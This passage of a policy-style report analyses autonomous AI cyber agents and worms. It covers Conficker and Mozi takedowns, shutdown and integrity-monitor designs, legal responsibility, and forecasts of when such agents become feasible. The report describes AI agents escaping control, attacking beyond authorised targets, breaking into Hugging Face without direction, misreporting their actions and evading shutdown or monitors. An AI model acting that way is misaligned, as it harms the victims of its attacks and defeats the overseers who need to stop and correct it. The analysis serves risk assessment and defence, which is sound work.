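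The new version also let infected computers pass updates directly to one another. In April the author used this to install a program that frightened people into buying fake antivirus software. Nearly a million people paid $50 to $100 for it, and police in several countries arrested members of the fraud ring in 2011. Security experts had feared something worse, an attack on the internet itself, and most members of the group thought their blocking had prevented it. The Rendon Group also mentions that publicity may have scared the author off, or that the author may never have planned a large attack.

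Members of the group called the attempt to clean the infected computers an "absolute failure". *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) used the group's records to track the infections. Nearly a million machines still had the worm six years after the group took over the addresses, and long after the worm's author had abandoned it. In the median country, infections fell by 37 percent a year. At that rate, five million infections would take about 33 years to fall below one.

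Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, had set up national centres to help internet providers notify customers and clean their machines. Asghari and colleagues found that these centres had no visible effect on infections with the Conficker worm. In many countries the worm disappeared more slowly than the old versions of Windows it infected, so its victims were apparently less likely than other people to replace their computers. Some providers may have ignored the infections because nobody controlled the worm any more. Ignoring them was short-sighted, because a machine that nobody has cleaned is often open to other attackers. About 15 percent of the internet addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a more dangerous program, also showed signs of Conficker, although the overlap was only 6 percent when the researchers compared records day by day.

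### What changes when the worm is an agent

A computer infected with Conficker waited for instructions if it could not reach the worm's author, so the working group could prevent harm without cleaning the infected machines. An agent that carries its own model and its own goal would not have to wait. The claim that such an agent might have no command channel is the most serious of the five, because defenders would then lose the method that worked best against Conficker.

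Some states may want a weapon that works without orders. Dubber and Lazar suggest that a small power could build a "cyber dead hand", which would retaliate automatically if an enemy killed the country's leaders or cut it off from the internet.

An agent with no human operator may still need a connection to a shared model, as the Toronto worm did, and defenders can cut that connection. Blocking an agent's command channel can backfire, however, if the agent escaped by accident, because its makers can no longer use that channel to tell it to stop.

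Spreading copies over many countries slows defenders down, but it didn't defeat those fighting the Conficker worm in 2009. The Chinese authorities agreed to block the worm's addresses soon after a public holiday ended. Other countries were slower. Some managers of national internet domains said they needed a court order, and a few thought their own laws forbade what the defenders wanted. Some managers later stopped blocking the addresses.

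Dubber and Lazar add that an agent could split one model across machines in different regions, with spare copies of each part. Without the spare copies, splitting makes an agent easier to stop. If a model needs ten machines and each is available 95 percent of the time, all ten are available together only about 60 percent of the time. With two independent machines for every part, the whole model is available about 98 percent of the time, but the agent needs twice as many machines. The agent would also be slow, because the parts would have to exchange data over unreliable connections. Dubber and Lazar acknowledge this and expect such systems to lag a few years behind what is possible in one place.

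Sceptics object that defenders would notice such large files being moved. Dubber and Lazar reply that thieves took hundreds of gigabytes in several well-known breaches, including a 2024 leak of AT&T's data, before anyone noticed. They also expect a careful agent to copy the full model only to powerful machines. Their reply is convincing for any single transfer, but much less convincing for a large outbreak. If defenders had only a 1 percent chance of noticing each transfer, they would have a 95 percent chance of noticing at least one of 300 transfers. They would probably learn that the agent existed long before they knew where all its copies were.

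Any one fix is less valuable against an agent that can use many flaws, but some barriers work regardless of which flaw the attacker uses. If a water company keeps its pumps on a network with no connection to its office computers, an agent with ten ways into the office still couldn't reach the pumps from there. Dubber and Lazar recommend this kind of separation themselves, and note that many organisations have put it off because of the cost or because they trusted their outer defences.

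An attack's speed matters most when nobody is monitoring the network. The PaperCut attacker took full control within minutes, too fast for someone who has to wake up and log in to stop it. But GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15 hours to get through a hardened network, and the Toronto worm needed about five days to take control of half of an undefended one. A company with staff on duty could disconnect many computers in that time.

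Defenders can block a worm or an agent without knowing whose it is. The Conficker group blocked the worm's addresses without knowing who wrote it, and Hugging Face locked out the last of OpenAI's agents a week before it learned where they came from. But defenders need the owner's name to ask for a shutdown command, to find out what the agent was trying to do, and to stop the same person from releasing another. Csernatoni and Pawlak use Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, to illustrate how hard identifying an owner could become. Its 1.5 million agent accounts belonged to about 17,000 people, and outsiders often had no clear way to tell who was behind an account.

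### What the makers could build in

An expiry date is the simplest safeguard because the weapon can shut itself down without receiving a signal. Conficker's author gave one to the version that sold fake antivirus software, which removed itself on 3 May 2009 and left the previous version in place. However, the makers have to decide in advance how long they need the weapon, and each new copy has to keep the date. The Toronto worm sometimes rewrote its own code, so a builder can't assume that every copy will keep it.

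Limits on targets are also easier to build into a fixed program than into an agent. The first version of Conficker checked whether the computer had a Ukrainian keyboard, perhaps because its author wanted to avoid breaking local law, but the second version dropped the check. A program can check a keyboard setting reliably, but an agent told to stay out of hospitals has to judge whether a server with an uninformative name belongs to one, and it may get this wrong even if it is applying the rule.

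The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy also suggests integrity checks, in which a separate monitoring program would regularly examine the agent's code and behaviour and disable the agent if someone had tampered with it or it had drifted from its task. These checks could catch some failures the makers did not foresee, such as a copy that has lost its target limits. They would work only if the agent could not alter the monitor, and the institute considers such safeguards immature.

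A shutdown command gives the makers more flexibility than an expiry date, but it must reach every copy, and enemies must not be able to send it. Mozi, a network of hijacked home routers and video recorders that appeared in 2019, shows how hard it is to meet both conditions.

In August 2023, someone sent devices infected with Mozi an update that replaced the original program and closed some of the ways into them. Activity collapsed in India on 8 August and in China a week later. *Who killed Mozi*, by the security company ESET, reports that the sender had signed the update with the correct private keys. The makers keep the private key secret and use it to sign commands, while every copy of the program carries a matching public key that can check a signature but not create one. Defenders who capture a copy therefore can't use it to forge a command. ESET concluded that the sender was either Mozi's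 creators or Chinese police who had forced them to cooperate.

Signatures matter even more for an AI agent, because it reads text that its enemies have written. If the model judged whether a shutdown message was genuine, a defender might get it to stop with a fake message, or it might reject a real order as fake. Separate, ordinary code should check the signature and end the program without any input from the model.

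The order did not eliminate Mozi. In *MoZombie*, Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen observed an average of about 12,500 infected devices a day in 2025, close to earlier researchers' counts from 2019 and 2022. They found no sign that anyone was still running the network. It used no flaw newer than 2022, and no new instructions appeared in ten months. Half of the infections lasted less than about ten and a half hours, so Mozi survives by infecting devices about as fast as it loses them. In one Pakistani provider's network, the number of infected addresses rose from 4 to more than 1,000, perhaps because people had connected old equipment. Mohammed and colleagues warn that the original operators could revive Mozi, since its devices still follow the old instructions.

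A shutdown command that reaches almost every copy of a worm may only delay its spread. If the worm has infected a million machines and the command stops 999 of every 1,000 copies, a thousand remain. If their number doubles every week, there will be about a million again in ten weeks. To prevent this, the command has to fix the flaws the worm uses as well as delete the worm, or the makers have to keep sending the command.

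The makers could design each copy to stop unless it regularly receives a signed renewal. A copy that lost contact would then shut itself down without anyone having to find it. This is probably the best design for avoiding an accident, but an enemy could disable the weapon by blocking the renewals. A state that wanted a "dead hand", a weapon that retaliates even after the state's leaders have been killed, could not use this design.

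A criminal has reasons to leave out a shutdown command. The command takes work to build, it mostly protects other people, and police who arrest the person with the key can use it. But criminals also want to be paid, so they often keep a channel for giving new orders. The makers of the Mozi botnet did, and whoever shut down most of the network used that channel. A curious student, who doesn't need such a channel, may never think of adding a shutdown command.

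### What defenders could do without the makers

Defenders have several ways to stop an agent that runs on a commercial model, but many of them don't work against an agent that runs an open-weight model on hijacked machines.

| Measure | Agent using a commercial model | Agent running an open-weight model on hijacked machines |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the model | Stops it until it gets another account or model | No effect |
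| Cut off rented cloud computers | Stops any part that runs there | Little effect, unless some of the hijacked machines are in the cloud |
| Seize command servers | Cuts off the operator | Little effect if the copies make their own decisions |
| Fix flaws | Slows its spread | Slows its spread |
| Disconnect a network | Protects that network and cuts copies there off from the model | Protects that network, but copies already inside keep running |
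| Clean infected machines | Removes copies | Removes copies and the computing power they use |

Withdrawing a model is the fastest of these measures. Csernatoni and Pawlak describe a case from mid-2026, when a US export-control directive required Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. In effect, this switched off both models for all customers. A government could presumably do the same during an attack, but companies using the model to defend themselves would lose it too.

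Rented computers, hosting and payments are similar choke points. Csernatoni and Pawlak want clear rules on who may obtain high-risk access to these services, how providers should detect suspicious use, and what legal authority providers have to cut off an attacker. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy recommends stronger identity checks by computing providers for the same reason. These controls would hinder an agent that rents machines to replace the ones it loses, but they would not stop it from using compromised home routers.

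The record of seizing servers is mixed even against ordinary criminals. Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs* reports that after a police and industry operation in March 2026 against Aisuru, another network of hijacked devices, only 9 percent of its known command addresses were still active, but the number of reported addresses was more than double what it had been before the operation. *Marked for Disruption* (2021) examined earlier operations against three criminal programs. Dorkbot and Upatre became much less active for a short time, but Dridex kept growing during a 60-day attempt to redirect its traffic, possibly because its operators had moved to servers that the authorities weren't tracking. All of these networks had central servers that could be attacked, but an agent whose copies could act alone might have none.

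Defenders' main remaining options against an open-weight model on hijacked machines are fixing flaws, separating networks and cleaning computers. These measures work, but they depend on action by thousands or millions of owners, and many owners ignored Conficker for years. Automatic updates help because the owner doesn't have to do anything. Asghari and colleagues recommend giving them even to people with unlicensed copies of Windows, since countries with more unlicensed software had much higher rates of infection.

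Defensive AI could shorten the response. Dubber and Lazar recommend systems that look for unusual behaviour instead of known malicious code, since an agent may behave differently on each computer. Such a system could disconnect a suspicious machine within seconds, but it would sometimes be wrong. If it monitors 10,000 computers and wrongly flags one in 1,000 each day, it will disconnect ten healthy machines a day. An office can tolerate that, but a hospital might not be able to, so it would probably require a person to approve each disconnection, which would make the response much slower.

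Defenders could also exploit an agent's need to read what it finds. Dubber and Lazar suggest decoy systems that lure it into copying itself somewhere isolated, and false data that makes it erratic or less effective. A decoy seems safer, because an erratic agent may stop or may do something its makers had told it not to do, and defenders have no good way to predict which.

Defenders can still limit the damage if nobody can remove every copy. A power company whose staff can run its equipment by hand, or a hospital with backups kept off any network, can keep working or recover while the agent is still running. Dubber and Lazar count such measures among the most valuable for this reason. The main drawback is expense, since a company has to train people and maintain equipment it may never need.

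### Who is responsible when the agent obeys nobody

The basic legal rule for an agent that belongs to a state's armed forces is Article 4 of the Articles on State Responsibility, which treats the conduct of a state's own organs as the conduct of the state. The UN's International Law Commission completed the Articles in 2001, and courts often rely on them. Nayak and colleagues conclude that it makes no difference whether a soldier or a piece of software carried out an action.

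A government is unlikely to escape responsibility by arguing that its agent had stopped obeying. Article 7 makes a state responsible even when its organs exceed their authority or ignore instructions. Article 23 sometimes excuses a state when a force beyond its control made it impossible to meet its obligations, but not if the state's own conduct caused the situation or if it had accepted the risk. A government that released an agent it could not recall would probably have done both.

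A responsible state would also have duties while the agent was still running. It must end a continuing violation and make full reparation for the injury. If it can't stop the agent, it could help most by telling the victims how the agent works and giving them any shutdown keys. That might expose secret exploits the state wants to use again, so it may well hesitate even though the victims need the warning quickly.

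The law is less clear about agents that a state did not deploy itself. Article 8 covers private groups that act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) calls this test exacting because a victim has to prove that the state controlled the particular operation. A government that gave an agent to a friendly hacking group might therefore escape responsibility for what the agent did next. Dubber and Lazar advise governments never to hand over such agents, since the group may be careless and the agent could spread far beyond its intended target.

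If ordinary criminals built the agent, their government is not automatically responsible for it. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory to violate the rights of other states. Governments disagree about whether this is a binding duty in cyberspace. If it is, and an agent spread to hijacked machines in dozens of countries, each country could have to take reasonable steps against the copies on its territory once it knew of them. Judging by the Conficker worm, many of these countries would not achieve much.

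Csernatoni and Pawlak are less confident than Nayak and colleagues that existing law is adequate. They agree that states remain responsible for the operations they deploy, but think responsibility becomes much harder to determine if an agent chooses its own targets or escalates an attack. The disagreement is mostly about evidence, because even if the rule is clear, a victim has to show whose agent carried out the attack, and an agent can leave false clues or misreport what it did.

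Autonomy makes it harder to hold individuals responsible. A commander might approve an agent weeks before it attacks, and then truthfully deny knowing what it would do. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions is meant to address part of this problem in advance. It requires states that have joined the protocol to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. *Democratic Accountability* notes that no state has publicly disclosed such a review for an AI-driven cyber tool.

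Csernatoni and Pawlak, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, propose continuing to supervise agents after they are deployed, with live monitoring, records of each agent's actions, limits on what it may do, and the power to suspend it if its behaviour changes. They would ban autonomous operations against hospitals, civilian infrastructure and the systems that control nuclear weapons, and require political approval and a written risk assessment for dangerous deployments. They also note that the EU's AI Act does not cover systems used only for military or national-security purposes, which may include the most powerful cyber agents.

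The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy makes similar proposals about approval and forbidden targets. It also proposes research into shutdown mechanisms that would still work after an enemy had captured an agent. It does not expect any single measure to stop a sophisticated agent reliably.

These rules would mostly bind governments and companies willing to follow them. They are still worthwhile, because careful organisations can have accidents too, and a tool that leaks from one may reach people who follow no rules. But a victim could use an agent's records only if the agent's owner released them. *Democratic Accountability* warns that a state could hold all the evidence international law requires and disclose none of it, even at home. After an accident, the state would have to release some of that evidence quickly to be believed.

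## How likely such an event is and how much harm it could do

The likelihood of a disaster can mean any of four things: the chance that people build a capable weapon, that it gets out (on purpose or by accident), that it spreads widely, or that it escapes control for good. The chance of the whole sequence is the product of these four chances, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have happened. If, to use invented figures, they were 90, 50, 10 and 5 percent in a given year, the chance of the whole sequence would be only about 0.2 percent, or one in 440.

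Multiplying the average probabilities of the steps underestimates the risk when the steps share causes. For example, better AI models make a weapon easier to build and also help it spread and survive. Suppose there are four steps, and experts think it equally likely that attackers have an easy job, with an 80 percent chance of success at every step, or a hard one, with a 20 percent chance. Each step then has a 50 percent chance on average, and multiplying the four averages gives about 6 percent. The correct figure is the average of 0.8⁴ and 0.2⁴, which is about 21 percent.

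Other connections lower the risk. A builder skilled enough to make a HACCA may also be careful enough to test its limits, and a worm that spreads fast gives defenders a strong reason to find and remove it.

A single figure also leaves it unclear which event it describes. In the invented example, the chance that the weapon spreads widely is 4.5 percent, twenty times the chance that it also escapes for good. A weapon can do harm without doing both. WannaCry did most of its damage in seven hours, while the Conficker worm survived for years after its author lost interest and did much less harm than experts had feared. The chances also depend on the weapon. People have already built crude autonomous attackers, so the chance that someone builds one is 100 percent, but whether anyone will build a HACCA is the main unknown.

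### When someone could build a HACCA

In March 2026 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy used AI models' time horizons to estimate when HACCAs might become feasible. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the time a human expert would need for a task at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. The institute used a month of human work, about 192 hours, as a rough stand-in for a HACCA's campaign.

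GPT-5.2 had a time horizon of 6 hours and 34 minutes on software tasks in December 2025. The time horizon would have to double about 4.9 times to reach 192 hours. At seven months per doubling, that would take 34 months, until late 2028. On cyber tasks, AISI measured a time horizon of 1 hour and 20 minutes in about mid-2025. Reaching 192 hours from there would take about 7.2 doublings, which at eight months each would last until the spring of 2030.

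The seven-month doubling time was already out of date. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) describes it as the trend from 2019 to 2025, but reports a revised doubling time of about 4.3 months since 2023.

Results from AISI's cyber ranges also suggest that the institute's forecast was too slow. In May 2026, the newer Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, a range that would take an expert about 20 hours, in six of ten attempts. The institute's cyber trend implied that models would not manage 20-hour tasks until around the start of 2028. The range is a single undefended network, so it is a poor substitute for a varied set of tasks, but it gives a more recent starting point.

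| Starting point | Doublings needed | If each takes 7 months (software) or 8 (cyber) | If each takes 4.3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software: 6 h 34 min, December 2025 | 4.9 | Late 2028 | Autumn 2027 |
| Cyber: 1 h 20 min, mid-2025 | 7.2 | Spring 2030 | Early 2028 |
| Cyber: 20 h on one range, May 2026 | 3.3 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2027 |

The updated calculations give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, roughly one to two years earlier than the institute's. The last column is based on the assumption that progress on cyber tasks sped up as much as progress on software tasks.

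Forecasters have recently tended to predict that AI capabilities would arrive later than they did. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, written by a METR employee, says that forecasts made only a month earlier already looked much too conservative. The best model at the time of those forecasts, Claude Opus 4.5, could handle tasks of about five hours, and the old trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. If task length doubled every 4.3 months, it would grow from five hours to about 35 in a year.

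A HACCA may well also arrive later than the table suggests. METR measured how long humans took on only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest, so a projection to 192 hours extends well beyond the reliable measurements. A 50 percent success rate is also low for an operation in which one mistake can alert the victim. At 80 percent reliability, GPT-5.2's time horizon was only 55 minutes. If that horizon doubles at the same rates, it will reach a month in September 2028 on the faster trend and in mid-2030 on the slower one.

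Reliability matters less when the attacker can try again. A model that writes a working exploit in one of 20 private attempts, at $20 an attempt, produces one for every $400 spent. The institute therefore suggests tracking the cost of each success as well as the time horizon.

The task sets also leave out skills that a HACCA would need, such as staying hidden for months, coordinating many copies and changing strategy when defenders react. The date of the first HACCA would depend on whichever of these skills improves most slowly. Models' time horizons for operating ordinary computer programs were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software work. Closing that gap would take about two more years at the faster rate, or three to four at the slower one. An attacker can avoid much of this work by typing commands instead, but opening an account with a cloud company may still require operating ordinary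 programs.

In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report* judged that fully autonomous attacks were not yet possible, but this soon became outdated. In July, OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone directing them, and by December two models had beaten AISI's hardest cyber range in all 23 completed runs. Neither event involved a HACCA, because the agents ran on computers that other people supplied and paid for.

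### The odds of an accident

The likelihood of accidental release is harder to quantify than technical progress. California's complaint includes more than 80 losses of control, but calculating a rate would require knowing how many agents OpenAI ran and for how long.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports measured rates for a related failure. The test, based on the Hugging Face incident, checks whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond what it has permission to do. GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards attacked something beyond the authorised target 48 percent of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

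That is a large improvement, but a small test can miss rare failures. Even after 300 clean runs, the failure rate could still be 1 percent, which would mean 200 failures in a test with 20,000 agents. OpenAI also wrote the test after learning what had gone wrong in July, so a good score is better evidence about that kind of accident than about others. And the improvement doesn't protect against someone who builds a weapon on a different model or trains the restraint out of this one.

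### What destructive worms have cost

Halstead and Righetti of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) made the most detailed estimate of harm. They studied worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data on many computers, but excluded worms that can change their own code after release. Their results therefore apply to AI as a tool for writing worms, not to the AI worms tested in Toronto.

To estimate the damage from NotPetya, Halstead and Righetti relied mainly on Crosignani and colleagues, who added up $1.8 billion in losses at eight companies outside Ukraine and $7.3 billion in lost revenue at those companies' customers. That total could be too high, because rivals may have gained some of the lost sales, or too low, because it omits governments and every company in Ukraine, where about three-quarters of the infections were. A cruder calculation, based on the Ukrainian finance minister's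 claim that the worm cost the country 0.5 percent of its GDP, gives about $2.6 billion worldwide. Halstead and Righetti settled on roughly $10 billion.

One analysis found no rigorous estimate of WannaCry's total cost, so it scaled up a figure of £6 million for English hospitals and got about $1 billion. Its upper limit is about $4 billion, which assumes that each of WannaCry's 230,000 infections cost as much as one of NotPetya's. WannaCry and NotPetya may have been the two most expensive cyberattacks ever. Both meet the $1 billion threshold for economic harm in a recent California AI law, but they fall far short of the $100 billion threshold in OpenAI's safety policy.

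Either worm could have been worse. To estimate the cost, Halstead and Righetti give more weight to scenarios from the insurance market Lloyd's, in which a worm encrypts tens of millions of computers and costs $85 billion to $193 billion, than to an extrapolation from WannaCry's growth. WannaCry's infections were doubling about every 1.2 hours when a researcher triggered its kill switch, and around 400 million computers ran versions of Windows that it could have attacked if nobody had installed the fix. Another 13 hours of doubling could have infected all of them, at a cost of $3.9 trillion if every infection cost the same. Halstead and Righetti reject that figure because growth would have slowed as the worm ran out of targets and people disconnected their machines, and because a company that has already shut down loses little more when the rest of its computers fail.

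### GovAI's model

The model centres on what Halstead and Righetti call elite exploits, the kind the NSA lost. An elite exploit must work without any action by the victim, let the attacker run code remotely, give at least administrator privileges, and affect software on more than 10 million systems. Brokers pay $1 million to $7 million for one.

They divide attackers into five classes based on RAND's scale. For each class *i*, they multiply the chance that its members are able to launch a destructive worm by the chance that at least one of them would be willing to do so in a given year. This gives *p*ᵢ. The yearly chance of an attack is then

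1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)(1 − *p*₄)(1 − *p*₅),

and multiplying it by the damage from one attack gives the expected yearly damage from the first attack.

Halstead and Righetti made their own estimates and surveyed cybersecurity experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Each cell below gives Halstead and Righetti's estimate, the median expert's and the median superforecaster's, in that order, as percentages. All the estimates assume no further progress in AI.

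| Class of attacker | At least one is willing | Can make an elite exploit | Can do the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hobbyist | 99 / 90 / 99 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 / 1 |
| One professional hacker | 85 / 85 / 99 | 0.1 / 0 / 0.5 | 8 / 0 / 7 |
| Team of ten | 4 / 60 / 90 | 6 / 1 / 25 | 33 / 5 / 50 |
| State team of 100 | 4 / 57 / 18 | 33 / 27 / 70 | 100 / 55 / 95 |
| State team of 1,000 | 3 / 35 / 5 | 95 / 94 / 95 | 100 / 98 / 99 |

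Everyone expects at least one hobbyist to be willing to release such a weapon, because there are about a million hobbyists. They disagree about organised groups. Halstead and Righetti think that fear of the police attention a worldwide outbreak would bring would deter gangs, and that fear of damage to themselves and their allies would deter states. Russia's NotPetya attack, for example, also hit Russian companies. Most of the superforecasters evidently doubted that police attention would deter gangs.

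Putting each column of medians through the formula gives a yearly chance of an attack of about 4 percent for Halstead and Righetti, 26 percent for the superforecasters and 38 percent for the experts. Multiplying medians is crude, because the person with the median view on one question may have an extreme view on another. Still, the absence of such an attack from 2018 to 2025 is some reason to prefer the lowest figure. The chance of eight years without an attack would have been about 71 percent if the yearly chance had been 4 percent, but 9 percent if it had been 26 percent and 2 percent if it had been 38 percent.

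Survey respondents then considered a future in which an open-weight model without safeguards lets a quarter of individual professional hackers develop elite exploits in three months. In the risk model, this ability adds roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first attack. When respondents estimated the risk directly, the median expert put the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 at 41 percent, about three and a half times the figure without the ability. The median superforecaster's estimate tripled to 15 percent.

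Respondents also estimated the total yearly damage from all such worms. The new ability raised the median expert's estimate from $15 billion to $67 billion and the median superforecaster's from $10 billion to $33 billion. Actual damage has averaged closer to $1 billion a year since 2009. Halstead and Righetti therefore find the respondents' starting estimates implausible, which is also a reason to doubt the higher ones.

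The result depends heavily on whether AI also helps with the rest of the worm. If a quarter of professional hackers can make the exploit but only 8 percent can do everything else, that class adds a yearly risk of 0.25 × 0.08 × 0.85, or 1.7 percent. If AI lets all of them do the rest, the class adds 21 percent. Models that can write advanced exploits can usually also write ordinary code, so the higher figure may be more accurate.

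The formula also understates the danger from large groups. An 85 percent chance that at least one professional is willing implies an average of about 1.9 willing people. If 2 percent of professionals have both skills, the chance that at least one willing person has them is about 3.7 percent, while the formula gives 1.7 percent. If a quarter have both, the chance is 38 percent, while the formula gives 21 percent. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that a separate term for the number of attackers might have been better.

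Their range for the damage from one attack matters as much. They used $1 billion to $150 billion in the model, although they had earlier chosen $10 billion as the lower limit. The shape of the probability curves matters much less. Changing it usually moved the median result by under 20 percent.

The survey was a small pilot. Eight experts answered the first round in the summer of 2025, but only four answered the second that winter. The figures in the table come from the second round. Halstead and Righetti recruited experts who were easy to reach, and some of these experts also commented on drafts of the study. The results can help show whether the risk is in the millions or billions of dollars, but they are not precise enough to distinguish $20 billion from $40 billion.

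### Whether the rarity of worms is reassuring

An obvious objection is that very damaging worms are rare. Halstead and Righetti use researcher Tom Johansmeyer's list of major worms from 1998 to 2023, which contains 13 from 1999–2004, two from 2007–2008, two from 2017 and none since. Only four of the 17 damaged data directly. There were two destructive worms between 2009 and 2025, which implies about a 13 percent chance of one in any given year.

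The eight years without an attack since 2017 are weaker evidence of a low risk than they seem. With 95 percent confidence, they rule out only a yearly chance above about 31 percent.

A common argument is that many people would have released worms but lacked the skill. In the early 2000s, one person could write a worm quite quickly. The ILOVEYOU worm of 2000, which infected about 50 million computers, took two weeks of work by one estimate. Microsoft then introduced email filtering and regular security updates, and the share of Windows XP users with up-to-date software rose from 5 to 90 percent after automatic updating became the default. Lone hackers largely stopped releasing worms, probably because it had become too difficult rather than because they had lost interest.

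The leak of the NSA's exploits in 2017 was close to a natural experiment in what happens when attackers get powerful exploits without having to develop them. NSA staff had reportedly spent nearly a year on the main one, EternalBlue. WannaCry and NotPetya, the first major destructive worms in eight years, soon followed. A third worm, EternalRocks, used seven of the leaked tools but had no destructive payload, and its author shut it down within weeks, after the press noticed it.

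But the same episode shows that skill in finding exploits wasn't the only limit. States launched both destructive worms. No hobbyist or gang managed anything comparable in the months before most people had installed the fix, even though the exploit, the hardest part, was available to everyone. Either the rest of the work was too difficult to finish in time, or the people who could do it didn't want to.

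Many groups that could release a destructive worm have little reason to. The most advanced states could have done so in any of the years when no such worm appeared. North Korea, which launched WannaCry, received at most $250,000 in ransom from it, but stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in a targeted attack. AI does little to change that comparison. The low base rate is therefore a reasonable guide to how states will behave in peacetime, but we can't infer much from it about what a million hobbyists would do if they gained this ability for the first time.

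### How close that skill is

In the summer of 2025, the median expert expected AI to give ordinary professionals this ability in 2031 or 2032, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2029 or 2030. (The study's summary gives the earlier date of each pair, and its body gives the later one.) Halstead and Righetti, who wrote the study, now consider these dates conservative. Claude Opus 4.6 produced working exploits for a set of Firefox flaws twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits.

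None of the Mythos exploits that Halstead and Righetti reviewed met all four conditions for an elite exploit. The closest gave complete control of computers running FreeBSD without any action by the victim, but too few machines run FreeBSD for it to qualify. Halstead and Righetti still could not rule out that a freely downloadable model as good as Mythos, without safeguards, would give moderately skilled hackers the ability they describe. If open-weight models have stayed four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, one matched Mythos Preview's April level between August and November 2026.

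The danger would probably be greatest soon after such a model appeared. AI can help attackers write exploits and help software makers write fixes, but it does less to get users to install those fixes. Halstead and Righetti expect it to take two weeks to three months for 90 percent of users of common software to install a fix, and they expect attackers to have the advantage during that time. After six to twelve months, defenders should start to benefit from new software that its makers checked with AI before release. The median respondents thought that giving selected defenders the model four months early would reduce the risk, though several respondents doubted that four months was long enough.

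### Harm that the model leaves out

The cost of an AI worm that adapts after release is more uncertain, since none is known to have caused a major outbreak. It can be roughly estimated from the cost per infected computer, which was about $2,600 in the Lloyd's scenarios and $17,000 for NotPetya. At those rates, a worm that destroyed the data on 20,000 computers before dying out would cost $52 million to $340 million, much less than NotPetya did. To do $10 billion of damage, it would have to reach between 600,000 and 4 million computers, or fewer if many other businesses depended on them.

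Neither study gives a comparable estimate for permanent loss of control. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy thinks it unlikely with early HACCAs but gives no percentage. In August 2026 Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident, predicted that within six months AI agents would probably be capable of keeping a hidden operation running inside an AI company. Google predicts that sophisticated autonomous attacks will emerge by May 2027. Both are forecasts of ability, and neither estimates the chance that a weapon escapes and nobody ever regains control of it.

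Some harm is also hard to express in money. Halstead and Righetti excluded deaths, damage to health and the political effects of attacks. The institute is particularly concerned that an agent attacking military networks could accidentally reach systems connected to the command of nuclear weapons. The government under attack might then have very little time to find out whether the intrusion was deliberate.
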